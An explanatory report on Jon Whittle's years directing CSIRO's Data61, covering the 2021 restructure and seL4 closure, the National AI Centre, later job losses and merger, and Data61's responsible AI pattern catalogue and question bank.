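# Jon Whittle at CSIRO's Data61 and Australia's responsible AI policy, 2020–2025

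## Jon Whittle, Data61 and the 2021 turn to artificial intelligence

Jon Whittle is a computer scientist who directed Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, from July 2020 to November 2025. In those years Data61 turned towards artificial intelligence, took in a new National AI Centre and built a large research program on responsible AI, while the federal government consulted on whether to regulate the technology.

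The Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO) is a statutory authority, a government body with its own Act of Parliament. It employed 5,221 people in the middle of 2021, according to its *Annual Report 2020–21* (2021). In August 2015 two federal ministers jointly announced that researchers from NICTA, a government-funded centre for information technology, would join CSIRO colleagues in a new unit called Data61 (CSIRO, 2015). The two sides became a single entity in 2016 after what Computerworld's *Data61 CEO Adrian Turner to depart* (2019) called a "difficult and drawn out merger". Whittle's profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, gives Data61's size as around 1,000 staff and affiliates. CSIRO counts students, visitors and contractors as affiliates, so the number of employees was lower.

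Responsible AI means developing and using AI so that it benefits people and society, and managing its risks, including those that come from the setting in which people use it. In 2026, on Melbourne Business School's podcast *In Business with AI*, Whittle summarised it as using AI "responsibly or ethically or properly". Data61's work on the subject before he joined led to Australia's AI Ethics Principles of 2019, eight voluntary principles for anyone who builds or uses AI.

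### From theorem proving to the directorship

Whittle finished a mathematics degree at Oxford in about 1994 without much idea of what to do next. On the podcast he recalled giving up on a careers library and, on his way out, picking up a magazine advertising a master's degree in AI at the University of Edinburgh. He had never heard of the field. He took the master's and then a PhD. He told Donnellan (2020) in an interview for CSIRO that he worked on automated theorem proving, in which programs search for mathematical proofs, when AI was "in a bit of a slump".

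He went from Edinburgh to NASA in California, where he applied AI to software engineering. Software engineering then became his main field. Back in Britain, he headed the computing school at Lancaster University, according to a biography from the podcast AI Australia. He also ran a project, with about 90 small firms and government bodies, that designed technology with its intended users, including homeless people and adults with autism. By 2020 he described his interest as how to "engineer values and ethics into software products" by changing the way developers work. He was then executive dean of information technology at Monash University in Melbourne and a founding co-director of its Data Futures Institute, which applied AI to health, sustainability and public policy. CSIRO (2020) announced his appointment on 4 May 2020, and its chief executive, Larry Marshall, called him "an excellent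 fit" because his work crossed disciplines.

Whittle's position was less senior than that of his predecessor, Adrian Turner, a technology entrepreneur who had spent close to two decades in Silicon Valley. Turner was chief executive of Data61, and CSIRO (2018) had announced that he would also join the Executive Team, the agency's top management group. Whittle became a director, like the heads of CSIRO's other business units, and had no seat on that team. Riley, in *Data61's Whittle marks a change in focus*, took this as a sign that CSIRO was putting less emphasis on data science as a commercial venture.

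As director, Whittle drew up Data61's strategy, which involved choosing which research fields would grow and which would close. But Marshall, the CSIRO board and the federal government set funding and agency-wide priorities, and Marshall answered for Data61's choices before the Senate.

Whittle gave five aims in the May 2020 interview: to learn about Data61 by listening to its staff, build "clarity of vision" with them, create opportunities for rewarding careers, make the unit visible abroad and "make a difference". These aims committed him to very little, but he was more revealing in his other answers. He wanted to refresh the unit's vision and asked "what really big things could we do together". He gave his motto as "less is more" and advised against spreading oneself too thin. He told Riley that company heads often did not understand AI or what it could do for their business, and that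 Data61 should help educate them. He started at Data61 on 27 July.

### The strategy of May 2021

Data61's managers presented the new strategy to all staff on 17 May 2021. Gernot Heiser, a professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) who led research in one of the unit's groups, took notes and later published them in *Dishonest and Contradictory* (2021), a post on his blog, microkerneldude. He warned that the notes were not literal quotations. According to them, the unit would do "fewer, bigger things", concentrate on AI, keep cybersecurity research only where it overlapped with AI, and leave "less aligned areas". Whittle had said something similar about focus a year earlier.

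The federal budget earlier that month had announced $124 million for AI, including about $50 million for the national centre inside Data61. But Heiser recalled vague statements about the new strategy from earlier in the year, so work on it had begun before the funding became public.

In its statement of 28 May, CSIRO (2021) named three goals: to drive the development and adoption of AI in Australia, to make digital technology central to the country's recovery and resilience, and to use digital technology to change how scientists work. It would recruit in machine learning, computer vision, language processing, software engineering for AI, and collaboration between people and AI, as well as in natural hazards, cybersecurity and digital manufacturing. It would create about 100 positions, 30 of them postdoctoral. Up to 70 people could be affected in the short term, fewer if CSIRO could redeploy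 them, and it expected headcount to return to about its existing level within two years.

The CSIRO Staff Association, the union for the agency's employees, called the news a shock and described the strategy as one "devised by incoming Director Jon Whittle". Data61's leaders had given it a breakdown:

| Effect of the restructure | People |
|---|---|
| Potential redundancies | about 57 |
| Fixed-term contracts ending early | about 8 |
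| Contracts ending on schedule in the affected areas | 4 |

Sydney stood to lose 38 people, Brisbane 17 and Canberra 6. The fields facing reduction or closure included formal methods and operating systems, transport, biological data science, legal informatics, wireless systems, optimisation and databases. Managers also planned to "reshape" robotics and the Engineering and Design program, which Whittle had singled out a year earlier as a "unique capability" that universities lacked.

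In an email to staff, Whittle called the plan "a reshaping and not a downsizing of our business unit". By his figures, about 70 of the 100 new jobs were "growth positions", including recruitment already under way, and the other 30 were postdoctoral posts, which are usually short contracts for recent PhD graduates. A stable headcount did not help a specialist in wireless systems who could not retrain in machine learning. The CSIRO Staff Association, the staff union, reported in *CSIRO Chief Executive justifies Data 61 job cuts* (2021) that Marshall acknowledged this to the Senate in June. He said that some people could retrain and others would "choose to go elsewhere", over a year or two.

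### The closure of Trustworthy Systems

Most of the public argument was about Trustworthy Systems, a group of about 20 people that Heiser had founded at NICTA. The group built seL4, a microkernel, which is a deliberately small version of the kernel, the core program of an operating system that controls the memory and processor all other programs share. The researchers wrote an exact mathematical specification of what the kernel should do, then a computer-checked proof that its code meets the specification in every case, whereas ordinary testing checks only some cases. The proof covers only what is in the specification and holds only if its assumptions about the hardware are correct. The group finished the first version in 2009, and seL4 was the first operating system kernel with such a proof, according to Heiser's conference talk *The seL4 Foundation*.

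The practical use is to keep a system's components separate. Trustworthy Systems gave the example of a modern car, in which a hacker who breaks into the entertainment system should not be able to reach the component with access to the brakes.

A CSIRO spokesperson explained the decision in May, telling the technology news site InnovationAus that this was a "mature area of technology" and "now well supported outside the organisation". On 3 June Marshall told a Senate hearing that the technology was "very mature and it's open source", meaning that anyone may use and change the code for free. He therefore found it hard to see how it could build an industry in Australia or bring a national benefit. CSIRO had also concluded that a company built around it was "not really feasible in Australia". He said that AI was the priority and that the agency had put its resources where it expected them to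 achieve more. Sadler reported in *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped* that Marshall agreed this made Data61 narrower.

Heiser disputed nearly all of it. In *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (2021), a post whose title mocks the claim of maturity, he listed what remained open. seL4 could stop one program from reading another's memory, but not yet from inferring its secrets from how long operations take. The group had no proof for the version that runs on several processor cores at once. The proofs also did not cover device drivers, file services or applications, and a whole system is only as trustworthy as those parts. Because these problems are large, Marshall's word "mature" fits seL4 as a product but not the research program.

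In *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!* (2021), Heiser cited several start-ups and defence projects that used the technology as evidence of national benefit. Marshall had cited as a lost opportunity a kernel that went into some two billion mobile devices for a one-time licence fee, but Heiser pointed out that this was an older kernel, which the group had stopped researching in 2006. He also argued that secure systems belonged in an AI strategy, since nobody can trust a self-driving car whose computer a hacker can take over. When Senator Anthony Chisholm asked what CSIRO was spending to keep such cars safe from hackers, CSIRO replied in writing with eight areas of work, including phishing, fake news and data privacy, but none about vehicles. seL4 had already protected an autonomous helicopter and army trucks in trials for DARPA, the US military's research agency.

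Heiser's charge that CSIRO contradicted itself is partly right. Management had told the unions that Data61 would leave areas that lacked critical mass, scientific edge "and/or" market demand, while the spokesperson described seL4 as well supported elsewhere, which implies some demand. But management was describing the whole restructure, and an area had to fail only one of the three tests. Marshall's point was that the industry in Australia was thin, which could be true even if American agencies and foreign carmakers supported seL4. Heiser's comparison with blockchain is harder to answer, because Data61 appeared to be keeping its blockchain research even though blockchain is no more AI than an operating system is.

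The remaining reason, priority, is the only one that does not depend on seL4's merits. Heiser accepted that his group did not work on AI, but he rejected the decision to prioritise it. "Of course we're not AI," he told InnovationAus, and he said that if AI was all the agency wanted, his group was "surplus to requirements".

Russell Yardley, a former NICTA board member, defended that kind of choice. He told InnovationAus that research agencies with limited money cannot cover everything, and that Australia should be readier to let go of "sacred cow" fields. He also said that the more advantage a strategy has brought, the harder it is to unwind. His argument supports managers' right to choose but does not show that they chose well here, and he said the considerations behind such a decision "just cannot be shared". Ed Husic, then the opposition's industry spokesman and a year later the minister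 responsible for CSIRO, called taking money from one field to fund another "a dead-end strategy". He said Data61 would need two years to assemble an AI team, after Australia had let much of its AI talent leave.

Whittle's responsibility for this is less clear than the headlines of 2021 suggested. In *A Story of Betrayal* (2022), Heiser traced the group's decline to the first budget cuts after the merger, when it lost more than a quarter of its core staff in a year, long before Whittle arrived. The group recovered, then shrank again from early 2020. But some of the worst episodes came in Whittle's first months. In September 2020 Data61 withdrew the money for staff whom UNSW had hired on its behalf, and late that year it returned a US Air Force grant it had already accepted. Heiser, who was bitter and had a stake in the dispute, blamed "Data61 management" for both and did not name Whittle.

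In his quoted remarks, Whittle defended the restructure as a whole, describing where the unit would grow, how many posts it would add and why this was not a downsizing. CSIRO's spokespeople and Marshall made the case against seL4 in particular, with claims about maturity, open source and national benefit. But when Whittle left in 2025, two CSIRO executives credited him with developing the strategy, in an email quoted in Information Age's *CSIRO's Data61, manufacturing heads quit*.

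Data61's seL4 research group narrowly survived its closure. Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, and A*STAR, Singapore's research agency, reportedly showed interest in acquiring the team. UNSW's computing school then offered to fund it until the end of 2021, as iTnews reported in *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*. Many of the operating systems specialists still left, and one client cancelled a contract worth millions. But in March 2022, Heiser wrote in *TS in 2022* (2022) that he had raised more research money in ten months than in any earlier year, most of it from government organisations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre added its support that June.

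CSIRO had said the work could continue elsewhere, and it did, but only because a university that had received no warning stepped in. Funders clearly did not think the research was finished. In June 2026 a member of Trustworthy Systems gave a workshop talk on clearing the "roadblocks" to a proof that seL4 prevents programs from leaking information through timing, the first of the confidentiality gaps Heiser had listed five years earlier.

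## The National AI Centre and the Responsible AI Network, inside CSIRO and out

The May 2021 budget provided $53.8 million for a National AI Centre (NAIC) inside Data61 to encourage Australian businesses to use AI. CSIRO announced in its *2021-22 Federal Budget Statement* (2021) that it would manage the centre.

Most of the $53.8 million was for four "AI and Digital Capability Centres", where small firms could get advice, training and equipment. The Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources' *Australia's AI Action Plan* (2021), launched in June by the industry minister, Christian Porter, divided the money between these and the national centre. His successor, Melissa Price, offered up to $11 million for each of the four in *$44 million to build AI and digital capability centres*. That left about $9.8 million over four years for the national centre, less than a fifth of the figure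 usually given. The Capability Centres scheme never opened. The Labor government that took office in 2022 set up a smaller one, and How reports in *AI adoption centres finally unveiled* that four "AI Adopt" centres shared $16.3 million in 2024.

The Action Plan cited a survey in which 63 per cent of businesses had difficulty knowing where to start with AI. The national centre was to coordinate the country's AI expertise, help small and medium firms adopt the technology, bring researchers and companies together, attract investment and align the Capability Centres' work. Its "sign of success" was that Australia would have the "foundations for a strong and connected Australian AI and digital ecosystem". The plan set no numerical target for this, which made it hard to tell later whether the centre had succeeded.

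Price opened the centre on 14 December 2021. Its first director, Stela Solar, started in late January 2022 after running global sales of AI products for Microsoft from Seattle. Sadler reported in *Govt poaches Microsoft AI head to lead new centre* that the Australian Information Industry Association, a technology lobby group, thought a national AI strategy needed at least $250 million, twice what the government had committed to the whole Action Plan. The Design Institute of Australia's *Responsible AI Network and the DIA's Practice Note* lists three themes in the centre's early work: moving companies from pilot projects to full-scale use, responsible AI, and diversity in the AI workforce.

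### Whittle's part in creating the centre

According to his profile page at Melbourne Business School, his present employer, Whittle "founded" the National AI Centre. In a farewell email quoted by Information Age, CSIRO's executives wrote only that he "led the creation" of it.

The government's documents present the National AI Centre as a ministerial program. Officials had consulted on an AI plan since late 2020 and received nearly 90 submissions. Ministers then decided to create the centre, fund it and put it in Data61. Porter (2021) did not mention Whittle in *Techtonic 2.0*, the speech that launched the plan, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The National Artificial Intelligence Centre is launched* names only Solar.

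"Founded" is therefore too strong. "Led the creation" is plausible, because Whittle ran the unit that turned a budget line into an organisation between May and December 2021. He may also have argued for something similar beforehand. In 2020 he wanted Data61 to educate company heads, which is close to what the centre later did, but the resemblance is weak evidence that his idea led to the policy.

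The centre's place in CSIRO also limited Whittle's control over it. CSIRO's staff page for Stela Solar described her as director of a centre "hosted by CSIRO's Data61". This suggests that she reported to Whittle, though CSIRO did not explicitly say so when it announced her appointment. Whittle answered to CSIRO's executives, who answered to its board. The minister had announced the program but did not manage the people who carried it out.

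When CSIRO (2021) announced Solar's appointment, Marshall introduced her and Whittle explained the centre's purpose. He said Australia had world-class expertise but needed "a strong, collaborative and focused AI ecosystem" to give businesses knowledge and skills. He also called the centre a chance to lead the world "in ethical AI". The centre's best-known program grew out of this second aim.

### How the Responsible AI Network worked

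Ed Husic, by then the minister for industry and science, launched the Responsible AI Network with the centre on 16 March 2023. The network gave companies advice on using and building AI safely, drawn from outside organisations it called Knowledge Partners. CSIRO (2023) organised the advice under six "pillars": law, standards, principles, governance, leadership and technology. It later added a seventh, design.

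There were nine partners at the launch, and the Governance Institute joined afterwards. CSIRO listed what each would bring:

| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Australian Industry Group | Support for both traditional and new industries |
| Australian Information Industry Association | Influence among its technology company members |
| Tech Council of Australia | Bringing the technology sector towards responsible AI |
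| CEDA, an economic policy think tank | Advocacy for AI as a driver of economic development |
| Standards Australia | Help for businesses in using technical standards |
| Governance Institute | Corporate governance, risk management and accountability |
| Gradient Institute | Training and technical guidance on ethics and transparency |
| The Ethics Centre | Discussion of the opportunity that AI presents |
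| Human Technology Institute, University of Technology Sydney | Skills, tools and policy advice |
| CSIRO's Data61 | Research on responsible AI design and on fair and secure AI |

Data61 was thus both the centre's host and one of ten partners. Three of the others were industry associations, and Google was a "foundation partner" of the network alongside CEDA. The list included no consumer group or trade union. That is understandable in a program meant to help companies, but it left the people affected by companies' AI with no organisation of their own among those writing the advice.

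Businesses nominated themselves through a form on the centre's website. They could expect guidance on good practice, tools, learning modules, what Solar called "practical guidance and coaching from experts", and membership of a "community of practice", a group whose members learn from one another. Some partners also planned events. Standards Australia's *New network to boost responsible AI use by Australian industry* (2023) announced a series of workshops for that year and reported 17 published AI standards, with 26 more on the way.

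Solar argued for the network partly on commercial grounds, saying that "no country in the world has yet worked out responsible AI" and that Australian companies could gain an advantage by doing so first. The centre had learned from talking to hundreds of organisations that data quality, privacy and security were among their main difficulties, and that many struggled to navigate international standards.

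It is much harder to say what the network achieved. CSIRO's launch announcement and its later page for the network do not give the number of members or of companies that used the guidance, and they include no evidence that any of those companies changed how they built or bought AI. The network was voluntary, and CSIRO did not describe any way of checking whether members followed the advice. The government thought the network worth keeping, and in 2024 it arranged for the four AI Adopt centres to take part.

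### The move to the industry department

By then the government had decided to move the centre and the network out of CSIRO. The May 2024 budget provided $21.6 million to bring the NAIC into the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and to set up an AI advisory body, which the government abandoned in 2025. The department's *Budget 2024-25* gives the funding period as five years, while iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024) reported four. Either way, the annual funding was larger than the centre's share of the 2021 money, although it also had to cover the advisory body.

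CSIRO had made its case for hosting the centre when it set it up, before the transfer. Marshall said Solar would help CSIRO "continue bridging the gap between industry and our world-leading AI specialists". *National Artificial Intelligence Centre*, a CSIRO text circulated on a university mailing list, described the centre as "uniquely positioned" to represent Australia's AI sector abroad. The common idea was that companies would benefit from a centre close to researchers, with partners in government, industry and universities.

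The department said it wanted to integrate the government's AI expertise "across AI policy development, programs and outreach" and make the centre its "flagship organisation for engaging with industry". FinTech Australia's *Policy Update*, a notice to financial technology companies, described the aim as linking AI advice across government.

The department had the stronger case, given what the centre did. Its tasks were to coordinate, advise and promote, and its director came from sales. It did not need to share a building with machine learning researchers, and the network had already treated Data61 as one of several outside experts. The department was also working on AI rules and on what became the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024, and businesses would have found it odd to get guidance from one body and policy from another. The drawback was that the centre became less independent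 of ministers, since CSIRO has its own board and a centre inside a department works directly for the government of the day.

Whittle does not appear to have commented publicly on the transfer. In 2025 the government appointed Lee Hickin, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft Australia, to run the centre. iTnews' *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO* lists developing AI policy and helping small businesses among his duties. In July 2026 the prime minister set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate policy, according to ChannelNews' *Albanese Unveils 'World-First' AI Office With New Rules For Data Centres*.

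### Data61 loses a fifth of its staff

The NAIC left CSIRO on 1 July 2024. On the same day, a Senate committee questioned Doug Hilton, who had succeeded Marshall as chief executive, about whether Data61 would lose staff.

Data61's leaders had already warned staff in March 2024 that a funding shortfall could mean cutting operations by up to 20 per cent, according to the CSIRO Staff Association. Hilton told Senator David Pocock that there were "no workforce plans" for the unit, according to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's official transcript, *Proof Committee Hansard* (2024). He said there were "thoughts, but there's not a tangible plan", and that a plan was probably "weeks and months" away. When Pocock suggested that any cuts would therefore fall on projects and systems instead of people, Hilton replied that he had not said that.

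He attributed the pressure partly to the end of pandemic funding. The government had given CSIRO $454 million over four years, which ran out in June 2024. Hilton said CSIRO had long known the money would run out and had not asked the government for more.

The dispute continued through the rest of the year, according to press reports that the union, the CSIRO Staff Association, collected in *Media on CSIRO job cuts 2024* (2024). In July the union's secretary, Susan Tonks, wrote to Hilton that "significant job cuts" were coming to Data61 despite his public statements. A CSIRO spokesperson replied that there was "no formal plan". In August the union put the expected loss at 120 jobs and asked Husic to step in. His office declined, saying that staffing was a matter for the management of an independent agency. In November Hilton told senators that CSIRO would make no additional cuts to research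 capacity that financial year. Later that month he told them it had no plans to cut Data61 in the years after.

A year later, hours before another Senate hearing, CSIRO acknowledged that Data61 had lost 120 people since July 2024. The union said that this was about 20 per cent of the unit, which implies a workforce of around 600 before the losses. It obtained the details in April 2026, after it had started a formal dispute under CSIRO's employment agreement. The categories it published add up to 118:

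| How people left Data61 | Number |
|---|---|
| Resigned from a permanent job | 25 |
| Resigned during a fixed-term contract | 34 |
| Reached the end of a fixed-term contract that CSIRO did not renew | 42 |
| Retired | 7 |
| Casual staff let go | 10 |

The union called these "shadow cuts", meaning that CSIRO had shrunk the unit without announcing redundancies. The figures support much of this claim. The loss matched both the 20 per cent in the March 2024 warning and the union's forecast of 120, and it would have been smaller if CSIRO had replaced the people who left. But the union was wrong about how most of the loss happened, because half of those people resigned. *The mood is ominous at CSIRO* (CSIRO Staff Association, 2025) records the union's October 2025 claim that CSIRO had let more than 100 fixed-term research contracts lapse in a year, but the union's own later breakdown shows 42.

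Hilton's statements are defensible in a narrow sense, because an agency can let its staff numbers fall without planning redundancies. His assurance about research capacity is harder to defend. The largest group of people who left, 28 in all, held early-career research positions, and another 14 were research scientists. Jobs of this kind are often on short contracts, which makes them the easiest to cut. The 2021 strategy had promised to add such jobs.

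The heaviest losses were at Pullenvale in Brisbane (28 people), Eveleigh in Sydney (21) and Clayton in Melbourne (20). The union told a Senate inquiry that the departures had ended a project on managing floods in northern Australia.

The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 3* sets out the longer explanation of its finances that CSIRO gave that inquiry. Spending on staff had risen by 24 per cent in five years, partly because CSIRO had hired with the pandemic money, and information technology costs had risen by 35 per cent. Of its more than 840 buildings, 83 per cent were past their technical end of life. In a separate statement, CSIRO said its government funding had grown by 1.3 per cent a year over 15 years, while inflation averaged 2.7 per cent. These figures explain why CSIRO had to save, but not why Data61 should lose a fifth of its people when AI was a national priority. In October 2025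 the new industry minister, Tim Ayres, told CSIRO to concentrate on AI, quantum technology and the move to net zero emissions.

In December 2024 CSIRO, the South Australian government and the University of Adelaide put a combined $20 million of new money into a Responsible AI Research Centre in Adelaide, according to ProcessOnline's *Government invests in responsible AI hub* (2024).

### Whittle's departure and the merger

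Whittle left on Friday 14 November 2025. CSIRO told staff two days earlier, in the same email that announced the departure of Marcus Zipper, the head of its manufacturing research. Whittle's former deputy, Aaron Quigley, had moved to the Australian National University the month before. Liming Zhu, a Data61 research leader who had written about responsible AI with Whittle, became acting director.

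CSIRO gave no reason for Whittle's resignation, and he did not respond when Information Age asked him about it. The union later wrote that he and Zipper had "jumped ship", which suggests that they saw the merger coming. The timing is consistent with this, since CSIRO began talking to staff about combining the two men's units later that month, but it does not show why either man left. Hilton and CSIRO's spokespeople had answered publicly for the job losses, so there is little on record from Whittle about how the cuts were affecting his unit.

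In March 2026, CSIRO formally consulted staff on merging Data61 and Manufacturing into a single research unit called Technology. It confirmed the merger in April, with the new unit to start in May. In its proposal, CSIRO argued that both units had to balance their own research against supporting the rest of the organisation, and that a single unit could set priorities and deal with outside partners more easily. It also promised more collaboration at every stage from first idea to practical use.

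The union saw the merger as the end of "the Data61 experiment" after ten years and a direct result of the loss of staff. CSIRO gave organisational reasons and did not mention savings, though it had spent the previous two years looking for them. The Senate inquiry, which reported in the same month, acknowledged the agency's structural funding problems and the risk that job cuts posed to Australia's own scientific capability, but recommended no extra money. In August the government replied, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response*, that CSIRO's board and executives were responsible for its budget.

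## Turning ethics principles into engineering practice

Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles describe what a good AI system should do, but not how to build one. Data61's responsible AI program set out to help engineers do so. At a Sydney conference in March 2023, Whittle said the principles were "actually quite difficult to operationalise into practice" and that Data61 was developing guidance, processes and tools for software engineers, according to InnovationAus' *Data61 puts AI ethics into practice*.

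Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, give the official wording of the principles, which in short is:

| Principle | What AI systems or their makers should do |
|---|---|
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | Benefit individuals, society and the environment |
| Human-centred values | Respect human rights, diversity and people's autonomy |
| Fairness | Be inclusive and accessible, and avoid unfair discrimination |
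| Privacy protection and security | Uphold privacy rights and keep data secure |
| Reliability and safety | Work reliably for the intended purpose |
| Transparency and explainability | Let people know when AI significantly affects them or is dealing with them |
| Contestability | Give people a timely way to challenge the system's use or output |
| Accountability | Make clear who is responsible at each phase, and allow human oversight |

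A hospital and a bank could endorse every line of this table and still not know which data to collect or which tests to run. Lu, Zhu and colleagues wrote in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) that without further guidance practitioners had "nothing much beyond truisms".

### From human values to responsible AI

Whittle had worked on a version of this problem before he joined Data61. He co-wrote *Human Values in Software Engineering*, a 2020 article that contrasted case studies of practice, with six others. Zhu and colleagues cited it among methods for building values into every stage of software development, and compared this research with two other approaches. The first was to issue principles. Governments, companies and research bodies had published nearly a hundred sets, which were hard to apply. The second was to design algorithms with mathematical guarantees of privacy or fairness.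 These algorithms covered only the few values that can be expressed mathematically, and most people affected by them could not follow how they worked.

Data61's program adopted the idea that engineers should specify, design for and test ethical qualities, as they already do with security. Harsha Perera, who co-wrote the 2020 article with Whittle, later helped write the program's question bank.

Whittle's colleagues at Data61 led the technical work. Donnellan (2022) introduced them in short interviews for CSIRO. Liming Zhu directed the software research program, and Zhu's stated aim was to put Australia among the world's top five countries in responsible AI science and technology. Qinghua Lu was science lead of the responsible AI team, and Didar Zowghi led the team's work on diversity and inclusion. Xiwei Xu co-wrote most of the main publications.

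Whittle is listed last of five authors on the 2021 chapter, fourth of six on the pattern catalogue and last of eight on the question bank. This order would fit a director who helped shape the program and explained it in public while Zhu, Lu and their colleagues did most of the research, but it does not show which ideas were his.

### What developers were missing

Zhu and colleagues begin their 2021 chapter by distinguishing trustworthiness, how well a system meets the principles, from trust, a person's estimate of that. People can distrust a sound system or rely too much on a bad one, so developers need to produce evidence that their particular users can understand.

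Zhu and colleagues also argued that nobody can write a complete specification for an AI system. People use AI because it can find its own way to a goal, so its developers cannot list every unwanted side effect in advance. A system may therefore achieve the objective it was given without producing what people wanted, which is known as the value alignment problem. Since no single safeguard could guarantee a good result, Zhu and colleagues recommended combining several and monitoring the system after its release.

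They then applied their framework retrospectively to a project that predicted crop yields. The farmers owned the data, so the project team used federated learning, in which each local server trains a model on its own data and sends only the model to a central server, which combines the models. The team had dealt with privacy and fairness in detail, but it had stated wellbeing as a general goal that nobody could measure, and it had not assigned accountability to specific roles. When a farmer withdrew, the team deleted the farm's data but did not immediately update the model that had learned from it.

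Interviews with other scientists showed similar gaps. For *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers between February and April 2021. Ten worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five on land and water. The interviewers gave each a summary of the principles beforehand. Nineteen discussed reliability and safety, but only eight discussed contestability and only three discussed human-centred values.

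The researchers found that teams typically assessed ethical risk once in a project and then forgot about it, which is a poor fit for a system that keeps learning from new data. Much of the work was also manual. One interviewee's team, for example, had gone through its data to make sure no frame had a person in it. Several interviewees pointed out that principles can conflict, as when protecting privacy makes a system less reliable, but they said little about how to resolve such conflicts.

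*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) also reported such tensions, based on interviews with CSIRO researchers and engineers. The two papers share four authors, including Whittle, and probably draw on the same interviews, so they are best treated as one study. Interviews with volunteers at a research agency can show what kinds of problems developers run into, but not how common these problems are in a bank or a recruitment firm.

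### The pattern catalogue and the book

The team's main answer was a catalogue of patterns. In software engineering, a pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring problem, described with its context, benefits and drawbacks. Lu and colleagues looked for patterns in research papers and in "grey" literature, which companies, governments and other organisations publish themselves. They searched up to the end of July 2022 and left out anything that covered only principles or only algorithms, which gave them 205 academic items and 69 grey ones. Each company counted as one grey item, so Microsoft's 13 relevant tools were counted together.

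The catalogue had grown to 63 patterns by the time Lu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services*, applied it to chatbots. It has three groups:

| Group | Patterns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, for regulators, managers and teams | 24 | An independent board that investigates failures |
| Process, for each stage of development | 17 | Checking whether a product needs AI at all |
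| Product, for the design of the system itself | 22 | A switch that turns the AI off |

Every entry sets out the context, the problem, the solution, its benefits and drawbacks, related patterns and known uses. The "AI mode switcher", for instance, lets an operator shut down the AI part of a system or review its decisions before they take effect. Its known uses include Tesla's Autopilot, which drivers can override. A known use is evidence only that a company has built something of this kind, not that it made the product safer.

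The catalogue often describes drawbacks frankly. For example, an ethics committee may lack the expertise to judge a particular case, and a code of ethics relies on employees to do the right thing with little enforcement. Including these drawbacks makes the catalogue more useful than a list of recommendations, because a manager can see what each measure requires and where it is likely to fail.

Lu and Zhu, with Whittle and Xu, wrote a book based on the catalogue, *Responsible AI: Best Practices for Creating Trustworthy AI Systems*. Its publisher, Addison-Wesley, took advance orders from late 2023, though Zhu dates the book to 2024 in *Australia has a strong hand. Are we playing it well?*

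Whittle previewed the book in a 2023 essay for ATSE, Australia's academy of technology and engineering. He advised organisations to define responsible AI for their own setting, and to make the definition specific enough that someone could show they had failed to meet it. He called AI's wider effects on society "arguably more important" than the risks organisations manage in their own systems. His examples were energy use, mining for minerals, and low-paid workers in Africa who labelled violent and racist text so that ChatGPT could avoid producing it. Most of the patterns concern one system or the organisation behind it, so they help least with these wider effects.

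### The question bank

The catalogue offers solutions, but a team also has to find out where its own system is weak. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) contains 245 questions for this purpose. Lee, Perera and colleagues reviewed 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk and took 382 questions from five of them: those of the US standards agency NIST, the European Union, Canada, New South Wales and Microsoft. They merged overlapping questions, then added 10 based on the EU's AI Act and 22 based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

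The questions come at three levels. An executive might ask whether all users can understand a system's results. A manager would then ask whether the team had designed the system to be interpretable from the start, and a developer would ask whether the team had looked for the simplest model that would work.

The questions are distributed very unevenly, with 57 on accountability and only four on contestability. This is because the ISO standard is mostly about management, and most of the frameworks did not deal with contestability explicitly. The bank therefore repeats a gap in existing practice, which is serious for anybody who wants to appeal against a decision.

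### A worked example: fairness in hiring

Suppose a company is building a system to rank job applicants and wants to apply the fairness principle. It could use *RAI Acceptance Testing* (RAI stands for responsible AI), a pattern in CSIRO's catalogue. In an acceptance test, the customer and developers agree in advance on what a system must do before the customer will accept it. The pattern extends this to ethical requirements, such as freedom from bias.

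The company first has to turn "fairness" into a testable requirement. It might decide that the share of women who reach the shortlist must be at least 80 per cent of the share of men. If 400 men and 200 women apply, and the system shortlists 80 men and 24 women, it has shortlisted 20 per cent of the men and 12 per cent of the women. The women's rate is only 60 per cent of the men's, so the system fails.

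But the company could have chosen a different test. Suppose 160 of the men and 48 of the women were qualified, and everyone on the shortlist was among them. The system then chose half of the qualified men and half of the qualified women, so it passes a test of "equal opportunity", which compares only qualified applicants. Lee and colleagues mention several such measures and warn that improving a system on one can make it worse in other respects. The pattern does not specify which measure the company should use. The right choice depends partly on why fewer women counted as qualified, and on whether biased managers made those judgements.

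The entry also recommends keeping a record of who fixed each problem and how, and perhaps appointing someone to lead the bias testing and review any bias that appears once the system is in use. Its stated drawbacks are that the tests may need frequent updating and cannot cover every case. For example, a company that compares results for men and women could still miss discrimination against older applicants.

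The company can then turn to the question bank. The first four questions below come from its section on fairness and the last from the one on contestability:

| Level | Question, in short | What the company could show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do you monitor bias in your data and models and document the results? | Shortlisting rates by group, before and after launch |
| 2 | Do you acknowledge the limits of your data sets? | How many women appear in the past hiring records |
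| 1 | Do you consider how the system will address diversity and inclusion? | Changes it made after consulting applicants with disabilities |
| 2 | Which demographic groups are you prioritising? | The groups it tests for, with reasons |
| 1 | Can people challenge a decision? | A person with authority to review rejections |

The company could truthfully answer yes to the first question even though its system had just failed the 80 per cent test, because the question is about monitoring bias, not the amount of bias.

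### Checklists and evidence

Lee and colleagues raised a similar objection to their own questions. Most take a yes or no answer, which they said could encourage a "checkbox mentality", in which organisations produce poor documents and procedures just so they can say yes. They said assessors should ask for evidence and the questions need measures of quality. They tried this in a framework for investors who wanted to judge how companies use AI. The project involved 28 companies, and the researchers adapted 42 questions, adding metrics and instructions for judging the answers.

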